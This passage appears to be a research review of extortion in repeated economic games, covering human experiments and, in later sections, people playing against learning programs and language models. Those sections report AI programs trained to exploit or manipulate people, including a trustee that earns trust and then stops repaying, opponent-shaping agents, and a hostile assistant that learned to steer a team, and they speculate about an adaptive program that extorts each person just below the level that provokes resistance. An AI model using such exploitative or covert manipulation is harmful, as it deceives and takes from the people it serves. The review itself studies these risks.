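*When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern, though it did not study extortion. It put 240 people into groups of four, with two members starting with £20 and two with £10. Beforehand, participants thought on average that the poorer members should give 40.4% of their money and the richer ones 37.5%, which would have fallen short of the target of half the group's money. During the game, the poorer members gave 62.3% and the richer ones 47.6%. In successful groups the poorer members gave 67.8%, and these groups ended up more unequal than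 the ones that failed. The poorer members made up for the others even though the chance of loss was 50%, lower than in the German experiment.

### Two kinds of pressure

The replacement option and the collective target both leave someone who refuses with little, but they do different things to everyone else.

| Situation | Partner who goes along | Partner who refuses | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
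| Strong extortion program, 2014 | 19.1 cents a round | 10 cents a round | The program, three times as much |
| Extortioner who can replace partners | About 16 cents a round | Nothing while out of the game | The extortioner, for ten rounds at most |
| Six-player climate group in the example above | €14.67 | €2 on average | Everyone in the group |

A single player who defied a double player could hurt them only briefly and bore the lasting cost alone. A fair player in the climate game could hurt the selfish players badly, but only by ruining the other fair players too. That may have stopped some fair players from refusing, even if they were angry enough to give up their own money. Neither experiment tested this, and neither varied the cost of refusing while keeping everything else the same. For instance, the replacement option also made the single players compete with each other.

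The two experiments also define extortioners differently. In the climate game, an extortioner was anyone who gave less than the fair share. The replacement experiment used a stricter two-part test, which 45% of double players met when they could dismiss a partner, but only 6% met when they couldn't. Milinski estimates, partly from these results, that about 40% of the population are potential extortioners. But if the same sort of student may or may not extort depending on the rules, 40% can't be a fixed proportion of people who extort.

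## Whether refusing changes a human extortioner's behaviour

The programs in the earlier experiments could not change, and the double players in the replacement experiment could drop a partner who resisted. Refusing in the hope of better terms makes more sense when the extortioner is a person who can adapt but cannot drop the partner.

### Why an extortioner might give way

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, worked out when an extortioner would earn more by easing its terms. They reversed Press and Dyson's set-up, so that the partner keeps to one strategy while the extortioner looks for the terms that earn it the most. They call a partner "unbending" if greedier terms always earn the extortioner less. Every generous strategy is unbending.

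The next table applies their result to the strong generous strategy from the 2014 experiment and shows the extortioner's average points per round in a long game.

| Extortioner's slope | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays the strong generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2/3 (mild) | 3.31 | 2.71 |
| 1/3 (strong) | 3.73 | 2.50 |

An extortioner earns more by getting greedier when the partner always cooperates, but with a generous partner, greed lowers both players' earnings. Each player's strategy then restricts the two players' payoffs to a line, and the payoffs settle where the two lines cross. As the extortioner gets greedier, that point moves down the generous player's line.

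Outright refusal is less effective at changing an extortioner's behaviour. An extortioner whose partner always defects earns 1 point a round at every slope, so has no reason to choose a more generous one. To provide that reason, the partner has to cooperate more when the terms improve.

Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt, at different speeds, and play still ended up fair as long as the partner remained at least somewhat unbending. But their extortioners try only to earn as much as possible. Someone who also gains from finishing ahead may have good reason to keep extorting, and Chen and Fu acknowledge that such players are hard to discipline.

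People seem to refuse partly to teach proposers. In *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game*, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) compared two versions of the ultimatum game, one in which proposers learned how the responder had reacted to an unequal offer and one in which they never did. Responders refused often in both versions, but less often when the proposer would not find out. Proposers who found out made more unequal offers, which Abbink and colleagues interpret as testing how much responders would accept.

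Slembeck, in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, found more competitive play and more conflict when people played the ultimatum game repeatedly against the same opponent. Perhaps both sides hold out because each has a chance to teach the other a lesson.

### Fifty-one pairs and a bonus for winning

Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, looked for extortion between people with equal power. In November 2016, 102 first-year biology students in Kiel played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with the same payoffs as in 2014 and without knowing how long the game would last. The analysis covers 49 rounds because a software problem spoiled the fiftieth.

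In one version, the students played without a bonus. In another, one randomly chosen player in each pair could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner over the whole game, and both players knew who had been chosen. In the third, either player could win the €10 this way.

| Version | Pairs | Cooperation rate | Rounds in which both defected | Pay per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
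| No bonus | 15 | 54.8% | 24% | 23.1 cents |
| Bonus open to one named player | 18 | 35% | 46% | 18.9 cents |
| Bonus open to either player | 18 | 35% | 45% | 19.0 cents |

Both bonus versions differed significantly from the game without a bonus on all three measures, but hardly differed from each other. The named players defected more often than their partners, in 69.3% of rounds compared with 61.9% (p = 0.017). Ten of the 18 named players finished at least 10% ahead of their partners, and two partners finished ahead by at least that much, although they had no bonus to win.

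Even the version without a bonus differed slightly from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because in all three versions each player received an extra €5 if the pair together earned more than 30 cents a round. A pair could miss this payment only by both defecting in at least two thirds of the rounds. Becks and Milinski added it to keep pairs from getting stuck in mutual defection, but it also made prolonged refusal cost both players more.

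### Did resistance change the extortioners?

Becks and Milinski classed 19 players in the two bonus versions as extortioners. The extortioners' partners could have earned more by cooperating fully, but often defected instead. If these defections had disciplined the extortioners, they should have become more willing to repay cooperation as the game went on.

In Becks and Milinski's experiment, extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners refused to give in. Extortioners who alone could win the bonus reciprocated their partner's cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30 (p < 0.005). When either player could win it, the rate did not clearly change. Becks and Milinski concluded that the extortioners had refused to be disciplined.

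However, this result is hard to interpret because players counted as extortioners only if they finished at least 10% ahead of their partners. Someone who began by extorting, met resistance and switched to an equal split early enough would have finished roughly level and been excluded. The comparison therefore leaves out the players whom refusal had changed most.

The experiment could still have detected partial concessions. If the named player had cooperated in 46 of the 49 rounds and defected in three, while the partner always cooperated, the named player would have earned €15.30 and the partner €13.80, enough of a lead to win the bonus. Average pay in that version was about €9.30. An extortioner could have eased the terms a great deal, kept the €10 bonus and still counted as an extortioner, but the group as a whole did not ease them. The players may have wanted a bigger lead for safety,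 since they did not know when the game would end and the partner could retaliate at any time.

### How little it took to count as an extortioner

A player who defects while the other cooperates earns 50 cents more than the other in that round. In every other round, the two earn the same. The difference in their total pay therefore depends only on how many more times one player defected than the other. At the average earnings in the bonus versions, defecting two more times than the other player in 49 rounds was enough for a 10% lead.

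Chance alone would often put one player at least 10% ahead. If two players each cooperated at random in 35% of rounds, this would happen in about three pairs out of four. In the version with a named player, it happened in 12 pairs out of 18. But ten of the 12 players who got ahead were the ones who could win the bonus, which chance doesn't easily explain (p = 0.039).

Becks and Milinski also required that the partner had not earned less in the block of about ten rounds in which he or she cooperated most. This condition is harder to meet by chance, because cooperating more lowers a player's own pay unless the other player responds. But two ordinary reciprocators whose cooperation rose and fell together could also meet it. The condition also partly guarantees the finding that extortioners' partners earned more when they cooperated more.

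Becks and Milinski acknowledge that the behaviour was "still not strictly extortion" as Press and Dyson defined it. They describe a spectrum from generosity to extortion, and say the bonus shifted what players would accept. Their test of the straight-line relation gave only approximate support when one named player could win the bonus, and they say they could not formally prove strict extortion when either player could win it. The test also looked for a line through zero, whereas an extortioner's line should pass through the payoff for mutual defection, which was 10 cents each in this game.

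The label "generous" has similar problems. In nine of the 15 pairs without a bonus, Becks and Milinski identified a generous player, one who cooperated in the first round, earned less than the partner and usually repaid cooperation. An ordinary cooperator whose partner sometimes cheats would also fit this description. After the game, the students rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"). Partners gave the generous players an average of 2.0, but the generous players gave their partners 4.4. Some of the players labelled generous may therefore have felt cheated.

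When only the extortioner could win the bonus, partners gave extortioners a 5.1. When either player could win it, partners gave extortioners a 3.5 and extortioners gave partners a 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These groups are small, but people may resent a winner less when they had the same opportunity to win.

In the game without a bonus, Becks and Milinski found generous players and no clear extortioners, which they take as confirming that extortion gives way to generosity. But the generous players had cooperated from the first round, so they had not switched from extortion under pressure. Some students may have avoided extortion because they expected resistance, and others may never have wanted to extort anyone.

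### What standing firm was worth

The extortioners earned significantly less than the comparison players in the game without a bonus before the €10 bonus was added to their earnings (p = 0.0037), and considerably more after it was added (p = 0.0001). Becks and Milinski conclude that extortion paid only because of the bonus, and that the extortioners would otherwise have earned more by being generous.

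It is unclear who was in the comparison group. The main text refers to generous players, but according to the figure caption, the test used the generous players' *partners*, who by definition earned more than they did. If the caption is right, the test compares the higher earners in one set of pairs with the higher earners in another. It would then show that the higher earners made less in the games with a bonus, excluding the bonus itself, but not whether generosity pays better than extortion.

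The bonus also explains why refusal could not have led to an equal split. Steady mutual cooperation would have paid each player €14.70 over the game, about €5.40 more than the average player earned when one named player could win the bonus. An extortioner who agreed to equal earnings would therefore have given up the €10 bonus to gain about €5.40.

The partner's one strong threat was to defect in every round. A player who always defects can't earn less than the other, so the named player would win no bonus. But carrying out the threat would have cost both players the €5 payment and most of their earnings from the game. The threat also gave the named player a reason to offer softer terms, but never equal ones, because equal earnings would lose the bonus too.

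### Refusal that sets a limit

In D'Arcangelo and colleagues' trust game, only the second player could extort, but the experiment is still useful because it varied how precisely the first player could target a refusal.

The predictions depend on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can earn more by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the second player cooperates in half the rounds. The first player then earns most by cooperating every time. But if the first player cooperates whatever happens, the second would earn more by never cooperating, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

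Extortion can be stable only if the first player would refuse a second player who took any more. To make that threat precise, the first player needs to see the second player's record, and can then set a minimum cooperation rate and refuse anyone below it. Any rate from one quarter upwards can then be part of an equilibrium, if the second player cares enough about future rounds.

D'Arcangelo and colleagues tested this with 112 students at the University of Trento. In 27 pairs, the first player saw only the latest move, and in the other 29, the first player saw the cooperation record. Students kept their roles for at least twenty rounds of live play and then submitted rules for a computer to follow. The table describes the second players and counts any cooperation rate of at least 25% but below 100% as extortion.

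| | Latest move visible | Cooperation record visible |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated, live play | 26% | 14% |
| Always cooperated, submitted rules | 48% | 24% |
| Tried extortion, live play | 63% | 86% |
| Tried extortion, submitted rules | 48% | 72% |
| Median pay, live play | 3.65 | 3.84 |
| Median pay, submitted rules | 3.80 | 4.14 |

As the equilibrium argument predicts, second players averaged more than the 4 points for mutual cooperation only when their record was visible. When only their latest move was visible, cooperation broke down partially, with median payoffs of 3.65 and 3.80, though D'Arcangelo and colleagues describe the result simply as a breakdown. They also define extortion broadly. In this version, the most common extortionate strategy in live play was to cooperate 95% of the time, or defect once in twenty rounds.

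Tit for tat was the most common rule among first players who saw only the latest move. Because they met a new partner every round, they gained nothing from any lesson they taught a second player, though the next first player might. Refusing to cooperate probably also cost them money, because most second players cooperated more than a quarter of the time, often enough to make cooperating the first player's better choice.

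Faced with this kind of refusal, nearly twice as many second players cooperated all the time, although the difference was significant only for the submitted rules (p = 0.03). This is the best evidence from either experiment that refusal can limit extortion. Refusal probably deterred people in advance, since there is little sign that it changed their behaviour once they had started. In live play, a second player's chance of cooperating in a given round closely matched how often that player had cooperated before, at least among those who cooperated more than half the time.

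First players who could see the record refused more selectively. None insisted on full cooperation, and the most common minimum was a 50% cooperation rate. In live play, 28% of them would accept a rate of only 25%, at which the second player keeps the entire gain from cooperation, compared with 17% of the submitted rules. About half the second players submitted a cooperation rate of 75%, which almost every first player's rule accepted.

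First players who saw the record, rather than only the latest move, cooperated more with second players who cooperated more than 75% of the time and less with those who cooperated less often. Showing the record therefore helped moderate extortioners and reduced what greedier ones earned. Refusal limited how much the second player could take, but the split remained far from equal.

### Does extortion serve cooperation?

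In his review, Milinski calls extortion a "prosocial" strategy because, he argues, it is mostly cooperative and leads the partner to cooperate, even though the extortioner gains most. The argument works if the alternative is mutual defection, because any cooperation a true extortioner obtains leaves both sides with more than they would earn by defecting throughout.

Becks and Milinski's experiment gives little support to the stronger claim that extortion makes people more cooperative. In the versions where extortioners appeared, the cooperation rate was about a third lower than without a bonus, and mutual defection was almost twice as common. The named players cooperated in 31% of rounds. These figures include pairs without an extortioner, and the bonus encouraged competition among them too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of extortion itself. Still, cooperation fell, whereas Milinski's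 description would suggest a rise.

The trust game fits his view better. When the record was visible, second players who took a moderate extra share got more cooperation than similar players whose partners saw only the latest move. But their partners cooperated because the record was visible, and a second player who always cooperated would have given them no reason to refuse.

Milinski also writes that people turn to a generous strategy after being punished in games between equals. Becks and Milinski did not observe such a switch.

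### When refusing is worth the cost

Refusing a human extortioner can raise a player's total earnings, because the early losses may bring better terms later. Over sixty rounds, a partner who always cooperates with someone playing the strong extortionate strategy can expect about 115 points. A partner who defects until the extortioner agrees to steady mutual cooperation does better only if that happens within about 32 rounds. With mild extortion the limit is about 13 rounds, because giving in earns more, which leaves less to gain from a fair split. If the extortioner never gives way, refusal lowers both players' earnings.

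How likely an extortioner is to give way depends mainly on what they would lose by doing so. In an equal game without a bonus, an extortioner who wants to earn as much as possible has reason to accept a fair split once greed earns them less. They must also be able to notice that greed is reducing their earnings, so a partner who cooperates more when the terms improve is likely to succeed sooner than one who only defects. When a large bonus depends on staying ahead, refusing lowers both players' earnings and can't make equality attractive to the extortioner.

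Neither experiment compared how people who were clearly extorting behaved after refusal and after compliance. To test the effect of refusal directly, researchers would identify such people from their opening rounds, randomly assign each a partner instructed either to resist or to give in, and include everyone in the results, even those who ended with an equal split.

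## People against programs that learn or are trained to exploit them

A program that learns from the person it is playing could demand less when extortion is no longer profitable, unlike the fixed extortioners in the earlier experiments. It could also learn how much inequality that person will accept and impose exactly that much.

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to programs that learn or are trained to exploit them. People have played a market game against programs that learn, a trust game against a program trained on a model of human choices, and repeated dilemmas against language models. None of these opponents was an extortioner that adjusted its terms, so this section relies partly on inference.

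### Teaching a program to give way

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had 681 people play a market game against computer programs that learned. Most played over the internet, and 50 played in a laboratory in Bonn. The person and the program each ran a firm that made the same product. In each of 40 rounds, both chose how much to produce without seeing the other's choice. The price started at 109 and fell by one for every unit the two firms produced together, and each unit cost 1 to make. As long as the price stayed above zero,

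profit = (108 − own output − rival's output) × own output

| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

In the game's Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units. Both would earn more if each produced 27, but either could then gain by producing more, much as in the prisoner's dilemma.

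In the third row, the person produces 54 whatever the program does. The program's best reply is 27, which leaves it with half the person's profit. The person is in much the same position as an extortioner, because the program earns less than the person but would earn even less with any other reply.

The researchers programmed five ways of learning. The best-response program chose the output that would have earned it the most against the person's last output. The fictitious-play program did the same against the person's whole record of outputs. The trial-and-error program kept moving its output in one direction while its profit rose and reversed direction when it fell. The reinforcement program tended to repeat outputs that had earned high profits, and the imitation program copied the output of whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. The instructions told people that the computer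 used "a fixed algorithm" but not which one.

To lead the best-response program, a person must first accept lower earnings. If both firms are producing 36 and the person jumps to 54, the person earns 972 in that round, 324 less than before. The program then cuts its output to 27, and the person earns 1,458 a round, 162 more than before the jump. Two such rounds recover the loss. Someone who looked only at the current round would never make the jump, which is why Dürsch and colleagues call this strategic teaching.

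Many people taught the programs. About 15% of first-time players produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against the best-response program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of returning players did so.

One returning player did better than steady leadership by repeating a cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Producing 108 units lost the player 108 points but drove the program's output to zero in the next round. If the random noise in the program's choices is ignored, the other three rounds then earned 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638. The player commented afterwards, "tricked him". The player's average was 1,520 a round, two points short of the best possible four-round cycle, while the program's was about 420.

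Most people did much worse than this. Against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs, first-time players earned on average slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296, but still more than the programs. Returning players averaged more than 1,296 against the best-response and fictitious-play programs.

How much a program lost depended on how it learned. The fictitious-play program changed its output slowly because it responded to everything the person had done so far. After ten rounds at 36 units, a single round at 54 would lower its next output by less than one unit. It settled at a profit of over 1,000 a round, the highest of the five programs. The highest average profit for any human player, 2,117 a round, was mostly luck, since the reinforcement program happened to settle on an output of around 10.

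The imitation program was the only one that people could not exploit. While the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more, so when a player tried to lead by producing more, the program copied the higher output and both profits collapsed. First-time players earned less than the program did, and less than half as much as they earned against the three programs above. Like the students who resisted extortion, the program did not accept the smaller share, because it compared its own profit with the other player's.

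In Press and Dyson's theory, a player who simply adjusts towards higher payoffs gives in to an extortioner. In the market game, the programs adjusted and gave in to people. So the side that can hold its position while the other adapts has the advantage, and a program that learns from the person it faces may lose that advantage.

People may also exploit this advantage more against a machine than against other people. Average output was 33% above the equilibrium level in the market game (17% in the paid laboratory sessions), but 9% below it in a similar experiment in which people played each other. This gap is wide, though the two experiments differed somewhat in length and prices.

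### A program trained on a model of people

The programs in the market game started with no information about people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained their program in advance against a simulated person.

Their main game for this purpose was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much of it as they like. Sending money pays only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled sum. If the investor sends all 20 units and the trustee returns half, each earns 30. An investor who sends nothing keeps 20.

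Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded how 232 people on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk invested when repayments were random. People generally sent more after the trustee had returned a larger share.

Next, they trained a small neural network to predict these investments. After each round, the network used what the person had just sent and earned to update its internal state, a summary of the person's history. From that state it calculated a probability for each of five ranges of investment. Training adjusted the network to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people had actually made.

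They then froze this simulated investor and trained a second program to play trustee against it. The trustee could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled money. Before each choice, it received the simulated investor's internal state and predicted probabilities, the latest investment and the round number. It learned by trial and error which repayments led to the best totals over all ten rounds. The candidate versions trained for between 200,000 and a million steps, far more than would have been possible with live participants.

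The researchers trained one trustee to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Both then played against new people, 209 for the greedy trustee and 155 for the fair one. During these games, the network updated its state from each person's choices and passed it to the trustee, so the trustee reacted to the individual. Neither program was trained further.

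The greedy trustee earned significantly more than the fair trustee and more than random repayments had earned (p < 0.001). The fair trustee produced a smaller gap in earnings than the greedy trustee or random repayments. Both trustees did slightly worse with real people than with simulated ones.

The greedy trustee made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% of the tripled investment. This meant giving up only a few units, since an investment of 4 units becomes 12, of which the trustee would return at most 9. Unlike the strong extortioner, which offered the same terms throughout, this program offered good terms until people trusted it and then made them worse.

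Random repayment is a weak baseline, however. A trustee that picks among the five repayments at random returns half the money on average. A simple rule, such as returning half for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, might also earn more than that. The experiment shows that a program trained on a model of people can take more from them than random repayment does, but not how much it gained by following each person's history.

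If a network is trained on the choices of people who played with a random trustee, its training data also contain no examples of resistance that worked. Those investors could not win better terms by holding back, because nothing they did affected the repayments.

Another of the team's tasks shows how much such a program depends on its model. On each of 100 trials, people chose between two squares, either of which might hold a reward. The program had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, but it could choose when to place them to make people favour a target square. The 157 participants chose the target on 70% of trials, although the equal number of rewards might suggest 50%. The program rewarded the target until people favoured it, then placed the other square's rewards on trials when people were unlikely to choose that square.

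Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version of their program to steer a standard learning algorithm. It achieved nearly 74% against that kind of learner but only 58% against simulated people. The version trained on people achieved 55% against the algorithm. A program that exploits one kind of learner well may therefore do little against another.

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-choice task and the trust game to test language models for similar weaknesses. Any such weaknesses could matter to people who let these models bargain for them.

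### Playing against language models

A language model can adapt to a person within one game because it receives the earlier moves and any conversation before each choice. GPT-5.2 worked this way in Anwar and Georgalos's study, but they reset it before each of the seven games, so it carried over nothing it had learned about a participant.

Anwar and Georgalos found that tit for tat described the model's play best in every version of the experiment, so the model did not behave like an extortioner. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in all but a few of these. After a person defected, the model almost always defected too, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. People punished less often and for shorter periods.

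In these games, mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round, mutual defection earned each 17, and defecting against a cooperator earned the defector 37. A game lasted five rounds on average. Against tit for tat, someone who always cooperated could expect 150 points, 45 more than someone who always defected (37 + 4 × 17 = 105).

About 40% of participants without chat played like people who always defect, and they gave up nearly a third of what they could have earned, even though they had no unfair terms to object to. Some of the refusal to cooperate with extortioners may therefore have causes unrelated to extortion.

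Distrust may be part of the reason. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment with five games in which people cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They expected it to be self-serving. This expectation seems to vary, since participants in Karpus and colleagues' one-round games expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person.

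*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection, according to Anwar and Georgalos's summary. An extortioner that never cooperated again after one defection would give a person no reason to resume cooperating, and would earn only the mutual-defection payoff from then on. GPT-5.2 was less rigid when it could chat before every round, punishing for less than one round on average.

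### Programs trained to shape another learner

Researchers have also trained programs to account for how their moves will change what the other player learns, a method called opponent shaping. In most of this work, the other player is also a learning program. The greedy trustee did something similar, but with a frozen model of people.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces the approach to a method called LOLA, in which each program anticipates the other's learning. Programs that learned independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting against each other, but a pair trained with LOLA arrived at tit for tat. A later method, M-FOS, also shapes the opponent's learning, but without an explicit model of the opponent.

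Shaping can produce exploitation as well as cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models trained as shapers outscored opponents that were learning from their own results. In one game the shaper averaged 2.98 points a step and its opponent 1.01. In another the opponent averaged 0.1, less than it would have scored under mutual defection.

A zero-determinant extortioner can't push its partner that low in a long game, because neither side's surplus falls below zero. The learning opponent could have protected itself by always defecting, and a person would probably have noticed that sooner.

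No published study seems to have tested a shaping program against people in a repeated dilemma, though one may exist. The closest experiment is a teamwork study, *Learning to Lie* (2025), in which a hostile AI assistant learned how people's trust in their teammates developed. It used this to gain influence over the group's decisions and harm the team's results. Both versions of the assistant succeeded, one using a model of trust from earlier research and the other a model fitted to data. The participants did not know the assistant was hostile and had no reason to suspect it, whereas an extortioner's partner at least sees each defection.

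### What an adaptive extortioner would probably learn

The fixed-program results allow some predictions about an extortioner that adapts. These are inferences, and no experiment has tested them.

A program built only to maximize its own points could be given two strategies, the strong extortionate one and the strong generous one. It would try both on many people and keep the one that earns more.

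| People it faces | Extortion earned | Generosity earned | It would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 students, 60 rounds, program undisclosed | 1.92 | 2.37 | Generosity |
| Wang and colleagues' students, 500 rounds, program disclosed | 2.94 | 2.26 | Extortion |

So the same program would become generous with one group and extortionate with the other, even if its learning rule contained no preference for fairness or exploitation.

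To estimate how much resistance would make extortion unprofitable, suppose each person either always cooperates or always defects. A program that plays tit for tat earns 3 points a round from cooperators and about 1 from defectors. The strong extortioner earns 3.73 from cooperators and 1 from defectors, so it does better as long as at least 73% of the people who would cooperate with tit for tat also cooperate with it. For the mild extortioner, the threshold is 87%.

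The students in the 2014 study were far below both thresholds. In the last ten rounds, 4 of 30 students facing an extortionate program always cooperated, compared with 19 of 30 facing a generous one. In the long disclosed games, students cooperated about equally with both programs, so extortion did not lower the program's payoff.

An adaptive program could also change strategy partway through a game. It might play generously until a person cooperates every time, then switch to strong extortion. Its earnings would rise from 3 points a round to 3.73 with anyone who kept cooperating. If everyone else fell back to cooperating 30% of the time, it would earn 1.98 from them. The switch would raise its average earnings if more than 58% of people kept cooperating. Nobody knows how many would, because participants in the fixed-program experiments met the same strategy throughout. But the greedy trustee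 learned a similar sequence that worked on real people.

Like the extortioners in Chen and Fu's analysis, such a program would ease its terms for someone who refused greedy ones and cooperated with fairer ones. But it would not need to offer an equal split if the person would also accept something in between. Under mild extortion, a person who always cooperates earns 2.54 points a round and would give up 1.54 of them by refusing. Under strong extortion, a person who refuses gives up only 0.91. Holding out for an equal split therefore means giving up more points as the terms get closer to equal.

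Small inequalities are also harder to notice. The mild extortioner defects against a full cooperator in about 15% of rounds, and the strong one in 36%. A program that started with an equal split and defected slightly more often every twenty rounds could find the rate at which each person begins to resist, then stay just below it.

This search would have gained little from the 2014 students. If the program had used strong extortion only on the 4 in 30 who always cooperated, it would have gained 0.73 points a round from each, or about 0.1 averaged over everyone. But refusal would have protected fewer people. Against a fixed extortioner, each person who refuses helps make extortion unprofitable, which protects everyone. A program that sets terms for each person can play fairly with those who resist and keep extorting the rest.

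### What would decide the outcome

Disclosure could increase or reduce resistance, depending on what people learn from it. Wang and colleagues could truthfully call their program "fixed", but that description would be false for an adaptive extortioner. People who know that a program responds to refusal have a reason to refuse, and those in the market game were willing to sacrifice earnings to teach a machine. People might resist least if they are told that the opponent is a machine but not whether it can change.

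People may also fail to notice that a program is steering them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to audit reward schedules like those in the two-choice task for hidden manipulation. Such an audit could reveal more than a label that only identifies the opponent as a machine.

Longer games give the program more time to learn what a person tolerates, and give the person more time to earn back what they lose by holding out. A program that needs 100 rounds to change its behavior would win most short games simply by being slow, as the fictitious-play program partly did.

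The option to leave matters most when only one side has it. Double players who could replace their partners extorted far more often than those who could not. If the person is the one who can switch programs, an extortionate program can't offer worse terms than its rivals for long. The person loses this protection if every available program has learned the same terms from the same population.

The ability to commit may matter more than any of these. Players can change the strategy of a program that updates after each round, but not of one that a company trains on thousands of people and then freezes, even if it reacts to each person as the greedy trustee did. Refusing a frozen program costs a person money and could influence only the next version, and only if many others refused too. People can also commit, for instance by following a rule they set in advance, but they have to bear the losses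 round by round.

### From student experiments to AI systems

The argument for applying these results to AI systems is that they have held up in different settings. When they didn't know they faced a machine, students in both Germany and China cooperated less with the strong extortioner than with the generous program. In the market game, people outproduced every program except the imitator, both on the internet and in the laboratory. Dezfouli and colleagues' program for the two-choice task, trained on data from an earlier study, did only about six percentage points worse with new participants than with simulated people.

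The arithmetic of extortion is the same whoever is playing, but predicting whether people will go along with an AI system is much harder. The extortioners in the program experiments could only cooperate or defect, in a game whose payoffs everyone could see. An AI system might explain its terms, make promises or describe an unequal split as generous. Conversation greatly raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2, but that model kept its side of the bargain, so its results don't show how well talking would work for an extortioner. The model dates from December 2025, and later ones may play differently.

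In real bargains, people usually can't see the other side's payoff either. Someone who doesn't know what a company earns from an agreement can't easily tell that it is taking three quarters of the gain. This could weaken resistance based on fairness, but it would also make it harder for people to learn that cooperating benefits them.

The small stakes may be the biggest obstacle. Investors in the trust game earned one US cent per unit, so someone who sent nothing in all ten rounds took home $2 plus a 40-cent fee. Investors therefore lost little money whether they refused or were exploited.

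Even small sums can change behaviour. Dürsch and colleagues added sessions to explain why people produced less in the laboratory than on the internet. Participants whose pay depended on their profits earned about €10 and produced 42.3 units a round on average, while others in the same laboratory received a flat €10 and produced 47.7. The flat-rate group behaved much like unpaid players on the internet, so the difference came from the incentive rather than the setting. People played less aggressively against the program when their own money depended on the result. They might also give in to an extortioner more readily when they could lose a job or a home by refusing, but these experiments can't establish that.
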